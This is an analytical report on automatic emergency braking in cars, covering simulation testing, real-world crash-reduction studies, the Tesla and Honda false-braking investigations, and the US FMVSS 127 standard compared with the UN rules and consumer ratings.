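Engineers become overconfident in a system if the simulator is easier than reality, and they look for defects the car doesn't have if the simulator is harder or wrong. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality. Earlier work found that only some failures seen in simulation recur on a physical vehicle, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system.

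Of the 235 studies, 6 tested AEB itself. Forty tested camera perception and only 7 tested radar perception, although many AEB systems rely on radar. Most studies tried to reduce the gap between simulation and real driving, often by making images, traffic or sensor data more realistic. A more realistic image does not necessarily change what the car does, but a tiny difference in timing can turn a stop just short of the obstacle into a collision.

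Engineers need to trace how a difference between simulated and real sensor data changes the car's behaviour and the test result. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one of four things (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). Only three measured all four, and even those did not necessarily connect them. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for tests that run the same scenarios in simulation and on a track and count those that pass in one and fail in the other, especially those that pass in simulation and fail in reality. With such counts for a given AEB system, a carmaker would know how far to trust its simulated results.

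### Why a good detector score is not enough

Engineers often evaluate perception on a public dataset of labelled recordings, which doesn't require a simulator. But a dataset tests the detector without the rest of the car, and the usual scores weight every error equally. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

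*EPSM* (2025) describes a junction where the software fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left that is about to cause a collision. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the software detects most other objects correctly. But a score designed to measure safety falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as the vehicle approaches.

Kaul and colleagues measure each detection error by the braking it would cause or require. For an object that isn't there, they add up the speed the car would lose by braking for it. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would need at any moment during the miss. On two public datasets, between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below their thresholds for a serious error. One false object lasted 19 seconds in front of a car travelling at 8 m/s. Braking for it would have been gentle, at most 1.6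 m/s², but would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s in total, nearly all its speed. An ordinary score would count it as 39 errors, one per frame, and weight them the same as 39 harmless ones.

These measures are better for choosing which errors to fix first, but they rely on simple assumptions about how the car and other road users move. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* also checks a safety-oriented score against collision rates in closed-loop simulation. Kaul and colleagues say their measures can't replace closed-loop tests, in which the car's tracker, trigger threshold and brakes all affect whether it stops in time.

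## The record on public roads

Once a system is in millions of cars, researchers can count crashes in police and insurance records instead of staging or simulating hazards. Regulators can also collect drivers' reports of cars that braked for no reason.

### Counting crashes that did not happen

The largest crash studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and carmakers pool their data. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds and analyses the data. For PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles. MITRE checked the vehicles' identification numbers against police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states between 2016 and 2023, and found 7.7 million of the vehicles in those reports.

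Police reports don't include the distance each car has driven, so PARTS measures exposure by counting crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. A car that spends a lot of time in heavy traffic will have more of these crashes whether or not it has AEB. If AEB works, cars that have it should hit the vehicle ahead less often, relative to how often other vehicles hit them from behind.

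| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Cars without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The ratio is 58 percent lower for cars with AEB, partly because those cars are newer on average and newer cars crash less anyway. PARTS adjusted for model year, vehicle type, weather, light, speed limit, the driver's age and sex, and other factors. It made a further correction for model years from 2020 on, because so few of those cars lack AEB. These adjustments reduced the estimate to 49 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 50. The interval accounts only for sampling error, and a flaw in the adjustments could matter far more, since they moved the estimate by nine points.

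False braking could also make AEB look better than it is if AEB cars were often hit from behind after braking for nothing, because the method would count those collisions as exposure. A later PARTS study checked the method against the distance each car had driven. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports that the study estimated a 50 percent reduction, compared with 48 percent from the usual method. If AEB cars were hit from behind much more often per kilometre, the mileage-based estimate would have been clearly lower than the usual one.

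### Rear-end crashes

The benefit grew from 46 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52 percent for 2021 to 2023. Every car with AEB in the study also had FCW, so these figures measure their combined effect. If the overall estimate of 49 percent is right, these cars would have had about 226,000 crashes without the systems, instead of the 115,248 in the table, so the systems prevented about 111,000.

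PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same data and reported a 55 percent reduction in rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries, but only a 42 percent reduction in those with fatal or serious injuries (confidence interval 36 to 47). This is surprising, because braking too late to prevent a crash can still turn a serious injury into a minor one. That removes the crash from the serious group but not from the total, so the serious group should shrink the most. One likely reason it doesn't is the type of vehicle hit. The January study found that AEB prevented fewer crashes into motorcycles, buses and heavy trucks than into cars, as the IIHS track tests would suggest, and such crashes can injure people badly.

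AEB was also less effective for older drivers, with a reduction of 52 percent for drivers under 25 and 35 percent for those aged 75 and over. It was less effective in full-size pickups, and its effectiveness fell by about 4 percent for every extra 1,000 pounds (450 kg) of loaded vehicle weight.

The newest edition, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026), covers 495,253 crashes and looks for conditions in which cars with AEB make up an unexpectedly large share of the cars that hit the vehicle ahead. It flags older drivers, curves and wintry roads. PARTS does not convert the shares into crash reductions, but the calculation used above does.

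| Condition | AEB share of cars that hit the vehicle ahead | AEB share of cars hit from behind | Unadjusted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 20.6% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Wet road | 21.0% | 36.5% | 54% |
| Snow or slush | 27.7% | 33.8% | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 30.5% | 36.0% | 22% |
| Straight road | 20.5% | 37.9% | 58% |
| Curve | 25.4% | 37.3% | 43% |

These reductions are all too high because they leave out the adjustment for newer cars. The differences between rows are more informative. The benefit on snow and ice is less than half that on dry roads. PARTS suggests poor traction or sensor trouble as the cause, but warns that the difference may instead arise because snowy regions have more cars with AEB. Comparing with cars hit from behind on the same surface removes much of that last problem. The physics also supports the traction explanation, since a system that times its braking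 for a dry road will start far too late on ice. On curves, the vehicle ahead may be outside the path that the software predicts for the car.

Other research groups have found benefits of a similar size using different study designs. In an IIHS study of 25 states, pickups with AEB had 43 percent fewer rear-end crashes per registered vehicle per year than pickups without it, according to FI Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*.

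IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* reports a comparison by its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), of six bundles of features on Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. HLDI uses insurance claims, which include many minor crashes that never reach the police. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that cars with only AEB and FCW had 13 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property than cars without them, and cars with the fullest bundle had 39 percent fewer. Claims for injuries to other people were 9 percent lower with AEB and FCW alone and 21 percent lower with the fullest bundle, but the 21 percent difference could be due to chance.

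HLDI's 13 percent looks small beside 49 percent because the claims cover every kind of crash. If rear-end crashes caused about a quarter of the claims, halving them would reduce the total by roughly 13 percent. The 39 percent is harder to interpret because the fuller bundles generally had newer versions of the technology as well as more features, so the gain may have come from better AEB, the added features or both.

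### Pedestrians by day and in the dark

In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS chose models on which pedestrian AEB was optional, so that she could compare the same model with and without it. She analyzed nearly 1,500 crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020, adjusting for headlight quality and drivers' age and sex. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), cars with the system had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes and 30 percent fewer pedestrian crashes that caused injury.

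Nearly 650 of the crash records had enough detail to sort by conditions. Pedestrian AEB reduced the odds of a crash by 32 percent in daylight and by 33 percent under artificial light, but made no difference at night on unlit roads. It also made no difference where the speed limit was 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning. Unlit roads often have high speed limits, so speed may explain some of the night-time failure. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

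PARTS found a much smaller overall benefit in its January 2025 study, 9 percent (confidence interval 3 to 14 percent). Its sample was more than ten times as large, with 4,168 crashes of cars that had pedestrian AEB and 12,883 of cars that didn't. The unadjusted reduction was 26 percent, so the adjustments removed about two thirds of the apparent benefit.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. PARTS included cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom early systems may not have been built to detect. It also compared different car models, and its correction for newer cars may have removed some real benefit if those cars are safer partly because of better pedestrian AEB. Cicchino's figure would be inflated if buyers who pay extra for a safety feature are more careful drivers, as they may be. The true benefit of these early systems is probably between 9 and 27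 percent, and the research published so far does not narrow that range much.

PARTS did not confirm the difference between day and night. Its 2025 study found no notable difference between lighting conditions. Its August 2026 study tested lighting again on 7,447 crashes and found no significant effect, but PARTS calculated that it would have taken about 10,900 crashes for a difference of the size it saw to be significant.

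| Light | Pedestrian AEB share of cars in crashes with people on foot or cycling | Pedestrian AEB share of cars hit from behind | Unadjusted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 26.5% | 32.4% | 25% |
| Dark, lit road | 23.9% | 32.0% | 33% |
| Dark, unlit road | 22.4% | 28.9% | 29% |

The systems look no worse in the dark in these figures. But only about 180 of the cars in unlit crashes had pedestrian AEB, so the percentage in the last row could be anywhere from 16 to 40 by chance alone. Newer cars also tend to have better headlights. Cicchino adjusted for this, but the raw figures include the effect of headlights in the apparent benefit of pedestrian AEB. Her finding of no benefit also came from a small sample, and from older cars. David Aylor, who ran the institute's track tests, said at the time that the systems that did best in the dark were too new to be in the crash data. The improvement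 in AAA's night tests between 2019 and 2025 supports that. So the 2022 result is good evidence about cars built up to 2020 but weak evidence about cars on sale now.

National totals are of little help in judging pedestrian AEB. US pedestrian deaths fell by nearly 11 percent in the first half of 2025, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), but the state safety officials who published the figure did not attribute the drop to any single cause. Pedestrian AEB can explain only a small part of it. If the share of cars on the road with the system grows by 6 percentage points a year, total pedestrian crashes would fall by about 1.6 percent a year if the system reduces equipped cars' pedestrian crashes by 27 percent, and by about 0.5 percent a year if it reduces them by 9 percent.

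### Tesla: unexpected braking under cruise control

In November 2021, owners of new Teslas began complaining to NHTSA about what became known as "phantom braking". The agency had 99 complaints by the end of the year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened an investigation into about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla.

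In the closing document, NHTSA (2026) counted 1,182 complaints made to the agency and 25,731 reports to Tesla, or about 25,900 after removing duplicates. The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within 1 to 3 seconds at motorway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers said this happened on sunny days with shadows on the road. Most drivers overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and the cars did not stop or leave their lane. NHTSA found no collisions.

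The braking happened only with adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving switched on, and did not come from AEB. NHTSA calls it "separate and distinct" from emergency braking, which runs all the time in these cars and sounds an alert when it acts. Many accounts of phantom braking confuse the two. The difference matters for safety because a driver can switch off cruise control to stop it from braking and keep the rest of the car's protection.

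NHTSA gave several reasons for closing the case. In February and March 2022, Tesla issued two software updates aimed at the problem. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The cars stayed in their lanes, and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision.

A simple calculation supports that last reason, except for drivers who follow very closely. If the driver behind brakes in the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by the speed lost times 1.5 seconds, which is 7 to 13 metres for a loss of 10 to 20 mph. At 110 km/h, a driver who keeps a two-second gap has 61 metres, but one who follows 10 metres behind could hit the Tesla.

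The closing document only hints at the technical cause. Some of the data Tesla supplied was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Together with the reports of shadows, this suggests that the cameras were detecting obstacles that weren't there, which radar data could have contradicted. NHTSA did not draw that conclusion, and it said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

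In October 2021, just before the complaints began to climb, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars running a test version of its Full Self-Driving software because of false collision warnings and false AEB activations (recall 21V846). Tesla told NHTSA that an update had caused them by disrupting communication between two chips in the car's computer. Better training of the detector would not have prevented this fault.

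### Honda: emergency braking with nothing ahead

NHTSA opened an investigation into Honda's AEB in February 2022, after drivers reported that their cars braked with nothing in their path. It covered about 1.7 million CR-V and Accord cars from model years 2017 to 2019. In April 2024 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can demand a recall, and added cars from model years 2020 to 2022, bringing the total to about 3 million.

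By then NHTSA had 2,876 complaints, with 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be connected to the braking, according to Carrier Management (2024), a trade publication for insurers. AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* reports 1,294 complaints and 112 injuries for the same announcement. Both injury figures can be right if some incidents hurt more than one person. The complaint totals presumably differ because they include different sets of reports.

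Honda argued that some customers may not have understood the system adequately, according to *Forward Collision Avoidance*, a summary of the case. This could plausibly explain some complaints. A driver who planned to steer around a slowing car may not realise why the system braked, and would report a justified activation, or at worst a nuisance, as braking for no reason. It is less plausible that misunderstanding explains all 47 crashes.

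In July 2024 NHTSA (2024) sent Honda a formal request for information about the braking system in these cars. In December 2025 the summary still listed the case under its engineering-analysis number. The agency has also upgraded a separate investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport to an engineering analysis.

| | Tesla Model 3 and Y | Honda CR-V and Accord | Honda Insight and Passport |
|---|---|---|---|
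| Function that braked | Cruise control and automated steering functions | AEB | AEB |
| Cars covered | 695,000 | About 3 million | 295,125 |
| Reports | 25,900 | 2,876 | 475 |
| Reports per 1,000 cars | 37 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Crashes | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| Incidents with injuries | 0 | 93 | 3 |

The figures for the Insight and Passport come from the document in which NHTSA opened that analysis. Tesla's cars have by far the most reports per car but no crashes, while Honda's have few reports and dozens of crashes. Severity may explain part of this, since emergency braking is usually harder than cruise-control braking. But the reports also reached NHTSA by different routes, and about 96 percent of Tesla's came from the company's own records. Complaints made directly to NHTSA amounted to 1.7 per 1,000 Tesla cars.

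### What complaints and crash counts leave out

Complaint counts don't give a reliable rate of false activations, because neither the distance driven nor the share of false activations that drivers report is reliably known. If the 3 million Hondas had each driven 50,000 km, or 150 billion km in total, the 2,876 complaints would come to one every 52 million km. The true rate would be one false activation every 5 million km if drivers report one in ten, but one every 52,000 km if they report one in a thousand. The complaints are therefore consistent with either a very good system or a poor one.

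The share of drivers who complain also changes with the news. NHTSA noted that complaints about Tesla coincided with the recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. The later fall in reports is therefore evidence partly that the updates worked and partly that news coverage had declined.

Missed activations barely appear in complaints. A driver who runs into a stopped car may not know whether the system should have braked, and may assume that the crash was their own fault. Crash data are more useful for finding misses, because each of the 115,248 cars with AEB that hit the vehicle ahead in the PARTS data is a possible miss. But the data show only that the car left the factory with AEB, and police reports don't show whether the camera missed the vehicle, the software braked too late, the driver overrode the braking or the system was off.

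False activations are nearly impossible to identify in crash data. One that ends without a collision leaves no police report, and one that ends in a collision looks like any other rear-end crash. The mileage comparison suggests that such collisions are too rare to change the overall result, and the 47 crashes reported for Honda are very few compared with the roughly 111,000 that AEB appears to have prevented in the PARTS sample. But nobody knows what share of drivers who crash after false braking report it, or how many of the 47 crashes the braking caused.

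Neither kind of data includes software versions. PARTS groups cars by model year, but two cars of the same year may run different software, and a single car's braking behaviour may change overnight, as the Teslas' did twice in early 2022. An average over model years 2021 to 2023 can hide an update that made one model worse. PARTS publishes only combined results and includes a vehicle class only if at least three carmakers contributed to it, so that nobody can identify a company. Its members decide by consensus, so carmakers have a say in which questions it studies.

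Carmakers could fill most of these gaps from their own records. General Motors did part of this for the study of 1,021 Cadillacs, which recorded every intervention and the distance driven. The same records for each software version, along with the sensor data from each activation, would show how often the systems brake falsely and, in many cases, why. PARTS has started to add telematics (data that cars send back to the manufacturer), so far mainly to measure mileage.

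## What regulations and safety ratings test

Regulators and rating organisations judge AEB mostly on test tracks. Their choice of tests matters because carmakers tune their systems to pass them. The US standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, is one of the strictest. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 and amended it that November. It covers cars, vans and light trucks up to 4.5 tonnes.

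### Speeds, targets and light

Every car must have collision warning and automatic braking that work above 10 km/h and below 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, or below 73 km/h for a pedestrian. The car must also avoid contact in track tests, but these go only up to 100 km/h for vehicles and 65 km/h for pedestrians. At higher speeds, the requirement depends on the words "operate" and "imminent", which NHTSA (2024) declined to define when carmakers asked. A car doing 130 km/h that starts full braking half a second before it would hit a stopped car loses only about 17 km/h, and no track test would detect such late braking at that speed.

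The eCFR sets out the tests with a vehicle ahead, all of them in daylight:

| Vehicle ahead | Test car's speed, driver does not brake | Test car's speed, driver brakes too softly |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Same speed, 12–40 m ahead, then brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

In the tests in the last column, a machine presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²) if AEB adds no braking. Testers can pick any value within a range. NHTSA had seen cars perform well at both ends of a range but inconsistently in the middle.

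The hardest combination has two cars travelling at 80 km/h, 12 metres apart, when the front car brakes at 0.5 g. If the front car reached that deceleration at once, the car behind would have to be braking fully within 1.5 seconds, when the gap would be 6.5 metres. Brake lag cuts this to about 1.2 seconds. Several carmakers objected that nobody should follow so closely, and Mobileye, which makes camera systems for cars, cited a median following time of 1.74 seconds, compared with 0.54 seconds in the test. NHTSA replied that even an attentive driver would struggle to avoid this crash. That seems right, and it is a reason for AEB to cover the case.

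The pedestrian tests use dummies, and the driver never brakes.

| Pedestrian | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking across from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult running across from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child walking out from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the lane, away from the car | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

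"Dark" means at most 0.2 lux, and testers run the dark tests once with low beams and once with high beams. The four cars AAA tested succeeded in 12 of 20 night runs at 40 km/h, so avoiding a crossing adult at 60 km/h every time would be a large improvement.

The parked-car test gives the system the least time to react. At 5 km/h, a child needs about 1.6 seconds to walk from the side of the parked cars to the middle of the test car's path. At 50 km/h, the car has to start braking about a second before impact, which leaves roughly half a second to detect the child, confirm the detection and decide whether to brake. In simulations by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, this time was 0.35 seconds. The November 2024 amendment corrected the test, which had turned out to be harder for very narrow cars than NHTSA intended.

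All the tests take place on a dry, smooth road without rain or fog, and never with a low sun ahead.

### One run, no second chance

A car fails the standard if it touches the target in any run. In NHTSA's rating scheme, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), a car could pass by meeting the requirement in five runs out of seven, and carmakers and suppliers wanted the standard to allow the same. AAA and two other commenters opposed this. NHTSA declined to allow repeat attempts, arguing that they suit a new technology and that AEB is no longer new.

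The number of failures a test allows strongly affects a car's chance of passing. A car that hits the target in one run out of five has an 85 percent chance of passing a test that requires five successes in seven runs. Under the standard, which allows no failures, it has an 80 percent chance of passing one run but only an 11 percent chance of passing ten. A carmaker that wants to be 95 percent sure of passing 20 runs needs a car that succeeds in 99.7 percent of them. To reach that rate, engineers will build in a margin, mostly by making the car brake a little earlier than is physically necessary.

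### Faults and off switches

The car must show a warning light when it detects a fault, including a blocked sensor, or when the system lowers its own performance below what the standard requires. Snow packed over a radar should switch the light on. A snowy road that only lengthens the stopping distance need not, unless the system responds by lowering its performance below the standard.

IIHS told NHTSA about a radar left misaligned after a crash and a camera left misaligned after a windscreen replacement. Neither fault triggered a warning. The 2024 standard has no detailed procedure for testing fault detection.

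Carmakers may not fit a switch that turns AEB off, except in police vehicles. AEB may turn off automatically in a towing mode, in low-range four-wheel drive or when another system would interfere with it. In nearly all cases it must be on again the next time the driver starts the car. Carmakers petitioned for an off switch and NHTSA refused. The ban keeps AEB working for drivers who would otherwise switch it off after one bad experience. But if a car brakes needlessly at the same bridge every morning, the owner's only remedy will be a repair.

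### A steel plate and a gap between parked cars

The standard has two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel trench plate, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick, lying flat in its lane. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart, one in each neighbouring lane. Testers run both in daylight, with and without driver braking. In the runs with driver braking, a machine presses the brake pedal 1.1 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, when it is about 24 metres away.

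The car passes if its automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) to the peak deceleration. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, wanted the test to allow no added braking, arguing that passengers would notice 0.25 g. NHTSA replied that testers can't reliably tell very light braking from wind and engine drag, and that braking below the limit is unlikely to cause a crash.

The limit applies only to peak deceleration. A car that braked at 2.3 m/s² for three seconds would still pass, despite losing 25 km/h, which is in the middle of the range Tesla owners complained about. A car can also give a false warning and pass, because the procedure only tells the tester to lift off the accelerator if a warning sounds. However, the requirement covers any braking the car does by itself, not just AEB in the narrow sense, and testers may have adaptive cruise control switched on.

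### What two scenarios can show

Suppliers and carmakers argued that the false-activation tests had little value. The Automotive Safety Council, a suppliers' association, said that a company could program a car to pass any specific test and that current sensors are less prone to the errors the tests check for. NHTSA partly agreed, calling the tests a baseline that is "by no means comprehensive", but kept them to stop old problems from coming back.

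The critics are right that passing these tests proves little. Suppose a car brakes falsely once every 100,000 km, at unpredictable places. A test run covers 111 metres, so it would catch this fault about once in a million attempts. The tests can only find a car that reacts to steel plates or to parked cars beside its lane. A failure is useful evidence of a basic flaw, but a car that passes may still brake for shadows or bridges. The standard forbids testing under bridges and overhead signs. This makes sense for the avoidance tests, where a false reaction could spoil the result, but it also excludes one of the best-known causes of false braking.

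UN Regulation 152 also has false-reaction scenarios with a curved road and a turning vehicle, which were better candidates for a third test. Porsche suggested using the UN set. NHTSA agreed that these situations were relevant but did not add them, saying that a regulation cannot test everything. But simple braking rules go wrong most in turning traffic, as Betschinske and Peters found with their own program at intersections.

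#### Paperwork or data instead

Before settling on the two tests, NHTSA asked for comments on two alternatives that could have covered more real-world driving situations.

One option NHTSA considered was to make carmakers keep documents showing that they had followed recognised development processes, such as the ISO functional safety standards, to suppress false braking. Volkswagen and the parts maker ZF supported this because engineers deal with false braking during development. Mitsubishi said nobody could predict and document every false-braking scenario. Stellantis's American company, FCA, argued that a safety standard should judge the finished car, not how a company designed it. Two safety and consumer groups would accept documents only in addition to tests. NHTSA chose to test the product, but said that such documents are useful and that it can obtain them when it investigates a defect.

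The other alternative was to require cars to record key data whenever AEB cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. The NTSB supported this because investigators can hardly tell whether AEB was active without stored data. Volkswagen said that judging an activation usually requires camera images, which most current cars cannot store. Bosch made a similar point, and others raised privacy concerns. NHTSA left the requirement out of this rule but said it might consider it when it next revises the rules for crash recorders.

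A threshold of a 20 km/h speed reduction would have captured only the worst events, since typical automatic braking in the General Motors study slowed the car by less than 1 km/h. Still, even without images, a count of severe activations per kilometre would have supplied part of the evidence missing from the dispute over this standard. The Alliance and Mitsubishi opposed the false-activation tests, the documents and the data recording.

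### The carmakers' case

The Alliance, Toyota, Volkswagen and a small sports-car maker, Glickenhaus, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the standard, mainly on grounds of feasibility and false braking.

NHTSA relied on tests of six 2023 models as evidence that its standard is feasible. One model avoided contact in every vehicle and pedestrian test except the hardest, in which it touched the car ahead in three of five runs, at about 5 km/h or less. Another model passed all five runs of that test. No model passed every test, but none had been designed for the standard, and the best performer cost less than the average new car. NHTSA also cited IIHS results in which 10 percent of the 2023 models tested and 56 percent of the 2024 models avoided a stopped car at 70 km/h in every run. US law lets NHTSA set standards that force companies to improve their technology, and the agency acknowledged that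 this standard does so.

The Alliance said NHTSA should have estimated how much false braking the standard would add. Toyota pointed out that cars will have to brake earlier at high speed and that no system can determine what the driver ahead intends. NHTSA called the claims speculative because no petitioner had supplied data. In its cost-benefit analysis, NHTSA assumed that false braking would stay as common as it is today, and it argued that estimated benefits 17 to 21 times the costs left plenty of room for error.

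Neither NHTSA nor the carmakers have measured how much the standard would increase false braking, though the carmakers have the data. The carmakers are right that avoiding a stopped car at 80 km/h means braking while the driver could still steer around it. NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 362 lives and to prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. The Honda investigation had 93 reported injury incidents in about 3 million cars. If those cars had been on the road for four years on average, and a national fleet of 280 million cars had incidents at the same rate, there would be some 2,000 injury incidents a year. That is well below the number of injuries the standard is expected to prevent or lessen, unless drivers report fewer than about one in ten incidents. This crude estimate leaves out deaths, and it counts all false braking rather than only the increase the standard would cause.

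#### Letting cars touch the target

Toyota and Volkswagen also asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, partly to reduce false braking. The agency refused, calculating that the change would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, 3 more serious ones and one more death among pedestrians each year, a loss equal to 4.9 percent of the monetary benefit of pedestrian AEB.

The concession would have done little to reduce false braking anyway. A car braking at 9 m/s² from 60 km/h needs 15.4 metres to stop and 15.0 metres to slow to 10 km/h, so the software could wait only 0.03 seconds longer before braking. The Alliance had earlier proposed allowing contact at up to 25 km/h in pedestrian tests above 30 km/h, which would let the software wait about 0.16 seconds longer at 60 km/h. In NHTSA's research on three cars, the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds between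 runs, so that margin would cover ordinary variation. But cars would hit people at up to 25 km/h, and NHTSA considers hitting a person unacceptable at any speed.

#### Recalls as the backstop

NHTSA relies on its power to order recalls to deal with false braking that its two tests don't catch. The Alliance called this unfair because a carmaker might have to recall cars for a side effect of meeting the standard. It compared the problem to early airbags, which injured people by inflating with the force the rules then required. NHTSA rejected the comparison because nothing in the AEB standard requires a car to brake for an empty road.

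That reply is legally convincing, but recalls are a slow remedy. The Tesla investigation took more than four years and ended without a recall, and the Honda investigation was still open after almost four years.

### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) challenged the standard in the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025. Its president, John Bozzella, had already said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). Three days after the filing, the new Trump administration told agencies to review pending rules. In February the government asked the court to put the case on hold, and the Alliance did not object. In a March 2026 status report, the government told the court it was preparing to propose giving carmakers two more years to comply. The case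 was still on hold that April.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking rule from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. The press release has "Extends" in its title, but the current deadlines remain until NHTSA adopts a final rule. The proposal, which has a 60-day comment period, would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add procedures for checking that a car detects its own faults.

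NHTSA justifies the delay with preliminary NCAP tests of 2025 models but gives no figures for them, so it is hard to say how far the cars fell short at high speed and in low light. Their shortfall need not contradict the progress NHTSA cited in 2024. A car can avoid the target in most runs and still be far from avoiding it in all of them, and the IIHS results that improved so quickly came from tests at up to 70 km/h.

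Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called it "remarkable" that such a large industry could not be ready in three years when 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB (Chase (2026), in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*). The 90 percent figure is weak support, because the voluntary commitment required so little of AEB systems. Chase also urged NHTSA not to weaken the standard. That concern is better founded, because the agency has asked whether the requirements are practicable and requested data on false braking, and both questions bear on the content of the standard as well as its date.

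The request for data could still be the most useful part of the proposal, because carmakers that want a looser standard now have a reason to publish their false-braking rates.

### UN rules and consumer ratings

UN Regulation 152 is less demanding than the US standard at higher speeds. When NHTSA compared the two in 2024, the UN rule required a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead only up to a relative speed of 40 km/h. Above that, it allowed a collision at reduced speed. It also allowed some test runs to be repeated.

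At the UN rule's figure of 40 km/h, on a dry road, braking can still prevent a crash after it is too late to steer around the obstacle. A car can therefore meet the UN requirement without braking until the driver can no longer steer clear. The US tests without driver braking include approaching a stopped car at up to 80 km/h, and at that speed a car that waited that long would hit the target. Most of the dispute over false braking comes from this difference in speed. The lower UN figure also means that the rule allows collisions at the speeds where people are most likely to die.

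The UN rule is broader than the US tests on false reactions. It includes the gap between parked cars and the scenarios with a curve and a turning vehicle, and it also has a general provision against systems that lead drivers to switch them off. That provision covers false warnings as well as false braking, while the US tests do not cover false warnings. But the provision sets no numerical limit, and an authority would find it hard to fail a car on it alone.

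Regulation 131 is the equivalent for lorries and buses, and it also includes a test with a gap between stationary vehicles. The United States has no such regulation yet. Two federal agencies planned to publish a revised proposal for heavy trucks in July 2026, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* (2026).

Unlike regulations, consumer ratings can be ignored by a carmaker at the risk of losing only stars or an award. They also tend to reward only collision avoidance. The IIHS tests always include something to brake for, so they don't check for false activation. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, had no false-activation test either when the Automotive Safety Council commented on the US proposal in 2023. It has since introduced new protocols for 2026.

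| | What the car must do | Test for false braking |
|---|---|---|
| US standard (from 2029, or 2031 if delayed) | Avoid contact in every run, up to 80 km/h without driver braking | Steel plate; gap between parked cars |
| UN Regulation 152 (as of 2024) | Avoid contact up to 40 km/h, slow down above that | Gap between parked cars; curve; turning vehicle |
| IIHS ratings | Avoid or soften a collision for a better rating | None |
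| Euro NCAP (as of 2023) | Avoid or soften a collision for a better score | None |

A carmaker that cared only about ratings would set its trigger threshold as low as it could. Customer complaints and the risk of a recall discourage this, but both come after the car is on sale. Ratings do work faster than regulation. IIHS replaced its old vehicle test in 2024 and saw much better results within a year, while the federal standard, first proposed in June 2023, may not bind anyone until 2031. But ratings do not improve every car. About 65 percent of new vehicles met NCAP's vehicle tests in the 2022 model year, and NHTSA noted that adoption of stability control and rear-view cameras had stalled at around 70 percent while they were rated but not required.

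## What safety standards require before software may brake

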